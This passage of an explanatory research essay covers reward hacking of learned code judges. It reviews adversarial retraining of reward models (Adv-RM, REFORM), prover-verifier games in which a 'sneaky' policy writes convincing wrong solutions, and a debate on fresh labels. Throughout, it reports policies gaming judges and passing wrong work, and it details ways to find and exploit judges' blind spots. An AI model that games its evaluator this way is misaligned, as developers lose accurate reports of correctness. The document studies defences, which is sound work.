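Gaming a judge is harder for a policy than for an image attacker because the policy usually has no access to the judge's gradients. One gradient shows the attacker how to change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once. A policy gets only one score for each program it writes. Suppose one in 100,000 of its programs falls in a blind spot, and it writes 512 programs per step for 250 steps. If that rate stays constant, it has about a 72% chance of writing at least one such program. If the rate is one in a billion, the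 chance is about 0.01%.

Image attacks also become weaker without the target's gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest direct attack and 64.2% under the strongest attack made with a separately trained copy. But Zhang and colleagues beat GPT-5's answer on every prompt using only the judge's scores, so keeping the judge's parameters secret is only a partial defence.

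The comparison is also limited because code is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but changing a token means replacing it with a different one, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. The argument about adding up tiny changes therefore doesn't apply directly. However, many choices in a program, such as names and comments, don't change its behaviour, and their effects on a judge could add up in the same way.

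Suppose a program has 20 variable names, each of which can be short or long. For each name, the judge slightly prefers one version, which raises the log-odds of acceptance by 0.1, while the other lowers them by 0.1. Random choices would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.45 in either direction. Choosing the preferred version every time would raise them by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7. This assumes the effects are independent, and Moon and colleagues did not test names one at a time. Go positions are discrete, as programs are, and KataGo was still exploitable.

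Image attacks usually target a finished classifier, but a gamed judge helps train the policy that games it, which makes the gaming easier to sustain. An attacker who fools a classifier with one picture often has to search again for the next. Each GRPO update changes the policy's parameters, so a trick that works on one task can spread to others. Zhang and colleagues trained on one set of prompts, and the attack succeeded on every prompt in a second set. The mistakes also remain in the policy after training ends and the judge is no longer in use. But the developer controls the whole run and can read the policy's programs, change the judge or stop the training, while the operator of a deployed classifier may never see the attacker.

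Gaming is harder when the developer can run a disputed program. If a judge accepts the middle-element median, running it on one list of even length can show that it is wrong. A picture has no equivalent test, but anyone can see that the altered panda is still a panda. Programs are much harder to check by eye, and the students in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted many wrong ones even though they could run them. Developers also tend to use judges for code that is difficult to run or has poor tests, so running the program is often a weak check, or not possible, where they rely on a judge most.

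## Retraining the judge on the inputs that fool it

Most of the judges discussed so far stayed frozen while a policy trained against them. Leike and colleagues give an early example from Atari video games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. A frozen model can't recover from this, because nobody adds the agent's tricks to its training data.

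In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to find inputs that fool the reward model. People would review these inputs, and the reviewed cases would join the training data. They compared the agents to red teams, which look for attacks an adversary might use. The method extends adversarial training, as used for image classifiers, to inputs that each need a new label. They warned that even if it worked, it might need more data than developers could feasibly collect. In their view, whether better reward models can stop this kind of gaming in practice was one of the biggest open questions about training with reward models.

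### Finding bad answers without a human label for each

In place of human review, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second judge. Their method, Adv-RM, deals with chat answers, not code, and works like this:

1. Take the judge to be attacked and a second judge, which can be the same kind of model trained on the same data in a different order. Rescale both so that their scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
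2. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target judge scores highly and the second judge scores very low.
3. Keep an answer only if the target judge scores it above the average for that prompt and the gap between the judges is far larger than for ordinary answers (more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean).
4. Pair each of these answers with an ordinary one that the target judge scores above average, and label the ordinary one as better.
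5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new judge from scratch, and attack that one.

With R₁ as the target judge's score and R₂ as the second judge's, the attacking policy's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

T is the target judge's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The penalty C is large enough that an answer scoring below T always earns less than one scoring above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, an answer that gets 1 from the target judge and −2 from the second judge earns 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that gets 2 from both earns 2 − 20 = −18. The attacking policy therefore learns to exploit mistakes that the target judge makes and the second judge does not.

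The method treats strong disagreement between the judges as a sign that an answer is both bad and unlike the answers they trained on (out of distribution). Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold model, as in the experiments on over-optimisation. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Extreme disagreement is therefore informative, but a developer who penalised every small disagreement during training would mostly be adding noise.

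The attack also worked on three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. According to human raters, it produced a pair of answers that the model ranked in the wrong order in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. There were only four raters and 50 examples per method. When a Llama model with 405 billion parameters replaced the human raters, the 83% success rate fell to 24%. Bukharin and colleagues think language models may underestimate the attack's success because the same answers fool them too.

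Retraining kept the judges useful for longer. With human preference data, quality peaked after about 80 steps under an ordinary judge, while policies trained against a retrained judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the version with a gold model, retraining only slightly raised the best score a policy reached, so the benefit came mostly from a slower decline after the peak. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference, since the retrained judge scored 84.0% on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and the ordinary one scored 83.3%.

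After two rounds, which tripled the compute from 224 to 672 GPU hours, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacking policy's answers are similar and the judge overfits to them. Bukharin and colleagues also tested a much simpler method that adds random answers to other prompts, much as *CodeScaler*'s training set includes solutions to other problems. This method was a strong competitor, though training with Adv-RM was more stable.

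If Adv-RM were applied to code, it could label a correct program as the worse of two. This is mostly not a problem in chat, where an answer with gibberish in the middle is plainly bad, but an unusual program may well be correct. For example, some algorithms find the median without sorting the list. If one judge accepted such a program and the other rejected it, step 4 could label it as worse than the middle-element median. A developer would have to run both programs to be sure the label was right, which brings back the need for good tests.

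### A cheaper search with less evidence from training

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for a judge's errors by steering a language model one token at a time, without training an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. To find good answers that the judge underrates, REFORM starts with a model trained to give good answers, takes the most probable next tokens, and picks the one that most lowers the judge's score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers that the judge overrates, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. Each answer is labelled good or bad according to which model wrote it, so nobody has to review it.

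Pathmanathan and Huang apply this to only 5% of the training pairs, choosing those with the lowest loss because earlier work suggests these pairs influence the judge most. They keep a new answer only if it reverses the judge's ranking of the original pair, then retrain the judge on the old and new pairs.

The tests of REFORM used two collections of preferences about safe and harmful answers. Answers were edited to include padding, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or harmful words in capitals. On average, the retrained judge lost less accuracy on these edits than the original judge, although it did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell after retraining from 63.3% to 62.7% in one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% in the other, or by about three and nine pairs out of 512.

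This is weaker evidence about reward hacking than the Adv-RM result. Pathmanathan and Huang stopped the PPO runs early and did not measure how long a policy could train before its quality fell. Their search most clearly beat simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores. The simpler methods were about as successful at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy exploits. For code, the choice of model would also be an unreliable label, since a model trained to write correct programs still writes many wrong ones.

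### A policy rewarded for fooling the judge

Labels are much less of a problem when every task has a known answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They call the policy the prover and the judge the verifier. The policy's goal is a solution that the judge scores highly, and its prompt determines whether that solution should be correct (the helpful role) or incorrect (the sneaky role). A program compares each final answer with the known one, so every solution gets a label automatically.

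Each round begins with the judge, which trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, with the same pairwise loss as *CodeScaler*. A further term, proportional to the square of each score, keeps the scores centred near zero. The policy then trains on a reward that depends on its role, the judge's score and the label. Suppose four solutions get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The rewards in each role would be:

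| Judge's score | Final answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | Right | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

If a solution scores above average, the policy gains the difference between its score and the average when the solution suits the role, and loses that amount when it doesn't. Every below-average solution gets −1, even if it suits the role, so the policy has to learn to be convincing in both roles.

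For the next round, Kirchner and colleagues went back to the original judge and policy and changed only the judge's training data. The new data included solutions from the starting policy and from the policies of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. With each round, the sneaky role needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones.

Sharing one set of parameters between the two roles could have slowed the sneaky role, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attacking policies with three different rewards. These also needed more steps to fool later judges. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a judge about one hundredth of the policy's size, measured by training compute. A judge one thousandth of the policy's size was exploitable until round 4, and training became unstable with an even smaller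 judge. A judge as large as the policy did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the policy can predict the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen settings could also explain the failures with the smallest and largest judges.

The method was sensitive to the exact reward. In one variant, a solution that didn't suit the role got a fixed penalty whatever its score. With that reward, the number of steps the sneaky role needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose later. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the judge could separate their solutions without checking the mathematics. A judge of code could learn the same shortcut if, for example, all the sneaky programs used long variable names.

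### The cost in accuracy

The game was meant to produce solutions that people could check, as well as a stronger judge. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the policy was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became much harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. Solutions written in the helpful role became easier to judge over the rounds, until they were about as easy as the starting policy's. But the policy also solved fewer problems in the helpful role. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 60% for that role, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone.

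Kim and Lee try to avoid this problem by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then keep it fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the judge can check it. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, and it is penalized for making a wrong answer convincing. In the sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

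On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but they point out that its policy could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the low accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests the judge had become stronger, but the experiment covered only two rounds. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

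### What code would need in place of known answers

Both versions of the game need a quick and accurate label for every solution. In school mathematics, a program can label a solution by comparing its final number with the correct one. This catches every wrong final answer but can miss faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Kirchner and colleagues want to extend their method to code, but expect it to be less useful where correct labels are hard to get. For code, the label would have to come from thorough hidden tests, a formal proof, or a trusted reference program run on many generated inputs.

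If the hidden tests have a gap, the game trains both roles and the judge on the same mistake. For example, if the tests for the median task contain only lists of odd length, the middle-element program counts as correct. The helpful role earns reward for writing it, the sneaky role loses reward for writing it, and the judge learns to score it above programs that fail. More rounds would make the judge better at recognising median programs that don't sort, but would also reinforce its high score for the middle-element program.

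The decoupled game also needs a way to check that translations are faithful. A faithful translation of a mathematics solution has the same final answer, but a faithful translation of a program has to behave the same way on every input. Developers can check this better than they can check correctness, because they can run both programs on any number of random inputs and compare the outputs without knowing the right ones. That would catch most careless translations, though not a difference that appears only on rare inputs. It would also confirm that a clear translation of a wrong program is faithful.

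### Whether the judge has to be robust

All of these methods try to make the judge harder to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains why that seems necessary. In many plans for making AI systems safe, it says, a second model helps train or check the main system. If this helper provides the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting it. The essay's best guess is that anyone with moderate resources can exploit every current learned system that does a non-trivial task. It therefore rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high risk.

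The main system doesn't have to be sophisticated either. In the Go study, an attacker that started with random parameters was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Against a hardened version of KataGo, it needed 6%, which is 20 times as long but still far less than KataGo's own training took.

A commenter in the online forum discussion of the essay questions whether the judge needs this kind of robustness, since it only has to be right about the programs the policy currently writes. Suppose people keep labelling the current policy's output. When the policy starts to write programs that fool the judge, people mark them as wrong, the retrained judge gives them low scores, and the policy has to try something else. A fragile judge then needs more labels, but the policy still ends up writing good programs.

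A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's programs falls in a blind spot of the judge, the odds of the model writing such a program double with each round of training, and people label 200 programs per round. In the first round, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. After five doublings, these programs make up about 3% of the output, and the chance is 99.8%. An exploit has to become common before it lowers average correctness much, and by then even a small sample will probably contain it.

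Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the Go study, replied by questioning how many labels this would take and suggesting that the policy might cycle between exploits instead of running out of them. This could happen if the judge trains only on recent output. For example, the policy might learn trick A until new labels train the judge to reject it. The policy then moves on to trick B, so the next set of labels contains no examples of A. After retraining on that set, the judge no longer catches A, and the policy can go back to it.

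The FAR.AI essay accepts part of the reply, saying that an exploit seems relatively easy to correct during training as long as it does not fool people and they respond in time. But it notes that some reward models gave high scores to gibberish even after repeated retraining, so developers still needed a KL penalty.

### What the experiments say about fresh labels

Kirchner and colleagues ran an experiment close to the forum proposal. They dropped the two roles and rewarded the policy only for the judge's score, as in ordinary training with a reward model. When the policy's accuracy fell below 20%, they stopped training, took correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of the run, and added them to the judge's training data. Then they restarted the policy's training from the beginning.

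The collapse generally came later with each round of retraining, for judges ranging from one ten-thousandth of the policy's size to the same size. This supports the reply, because labelling the policy's own output made its exploits harder to find. But one size of judge got worse in some rounds, and the retrained judges resisted other kinds of attack only some of the time. The policy also restarted in every round, whereas a developer collecting fresh labels would usually keep training the same policy.

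None of these experiments ran long enough to show cycling or to rule it out. Bukharin, Kirchner, Kim and their colleagues all took the simple precaution of keeping the old examples, but those examples can still become a smaller share of the training data. Kirchner and colleagues kept the total number of solutions per problem constant, so each new round's exploits left less room for earlier ones. Kim and Lee gave each round twice the weight of the one before. This makes little difference over two rounds, but after ten, the oldest round would make up less than 0.1% of the mixture.

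Adv-RM needed only about 1,000 pairs per round, with no human labels for them, to stop one particular attack after two rounds. Other attacks may still work. In a 2017 study cited in the essay, image classifiers trained on small changes withstood the usual attacks but still failed on pictures made to fool other models. The calculation by Gao and colleagues also suggests diminishing returns. If the gain from retraining the judge k times grows with ln k, going from 50 retrainings to 100 adds only as much as going from one to two.

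Labeling code by hand would be slow. Reviewers in the CriticGPT study spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and at that rate each round of 1,000 labels would take more than 800 hours. Students in the study by Wen and colleagues had at most 10 minutes per program, so the same number of labels would take less than 170 hours. But those students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the policy wrote after training.

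Sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If one program in 10,000 contains a certain security flaw, people would have to label about 30,000 programs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Such a flaw is too rare to add much to the policy's average reward, so training may never make it common, but it could still seriously harm whoever runs the program.

The reply is therefore convincing for errors that become common and that labellers recognise, as long as the labels arrive before the policy has changed much. It does not show that labels will be affordable for difficult code, and Gleave's doubt about cycling remains untested. Developers can use both approaches, because a search such as Adv-RM can find some errors before the policy does, leaving fewer for people to catch during training.

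### When the labeller has the same blind spot

Both sides of this argument assume that someone or something can tell that the policy's exploit is wrong. Suppose, as before, that reviewers always accept the middle-element median but reject some correct functions. A policy trained on the judge's score writes the middle-element version more and more often. The developers label all of these new programs "correct", so each round of retraining raises the judge's score for the incorrect function.

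A perfectly robust judge would not help either. It would match the reviewers' verdicts on every possible program, so no search could find a disagreement, but it would still prefer the middle-element median because the reviewers do.

Wen and colleagues' experiment comes close to this extreme case. Their two-test rule checked every program the policy wrote, so the policy had no learned judge to exploit and fresh verdicts came without delay. Reviewers still accepted far more wrong programs after training than before.

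Adv-RM has a similar gap. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a bad answer that all the judges overrate. The reward formula even penalizes such answers. If two judges trained on the same reviewers' labels both score the middle-element median at 1.5, then with λ = 10 the attacking policy's reward for writing it is 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. The policy would get a higher reward for a program that only the target judge overrates. A second judge trained on labels from people with different testing habits would be more useful than one trained on the same labels in a different order.

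Retraining can also make the labeller's job harder. As the judge improved in Kirchner and colleagues' game, the sneaky solutions that still fooled it became subtler. GPT-4 rated more of each solution as sound, though it could still find a flawed part. Human contractors became less accurate at judging these solutions over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The contractors' mistakes did not affect the judge's training because its labels came from known answers. If a judge of code learned from human verdicts instead, reviewers would be most likely to mislabel the programs that still fooled it after several rounds.
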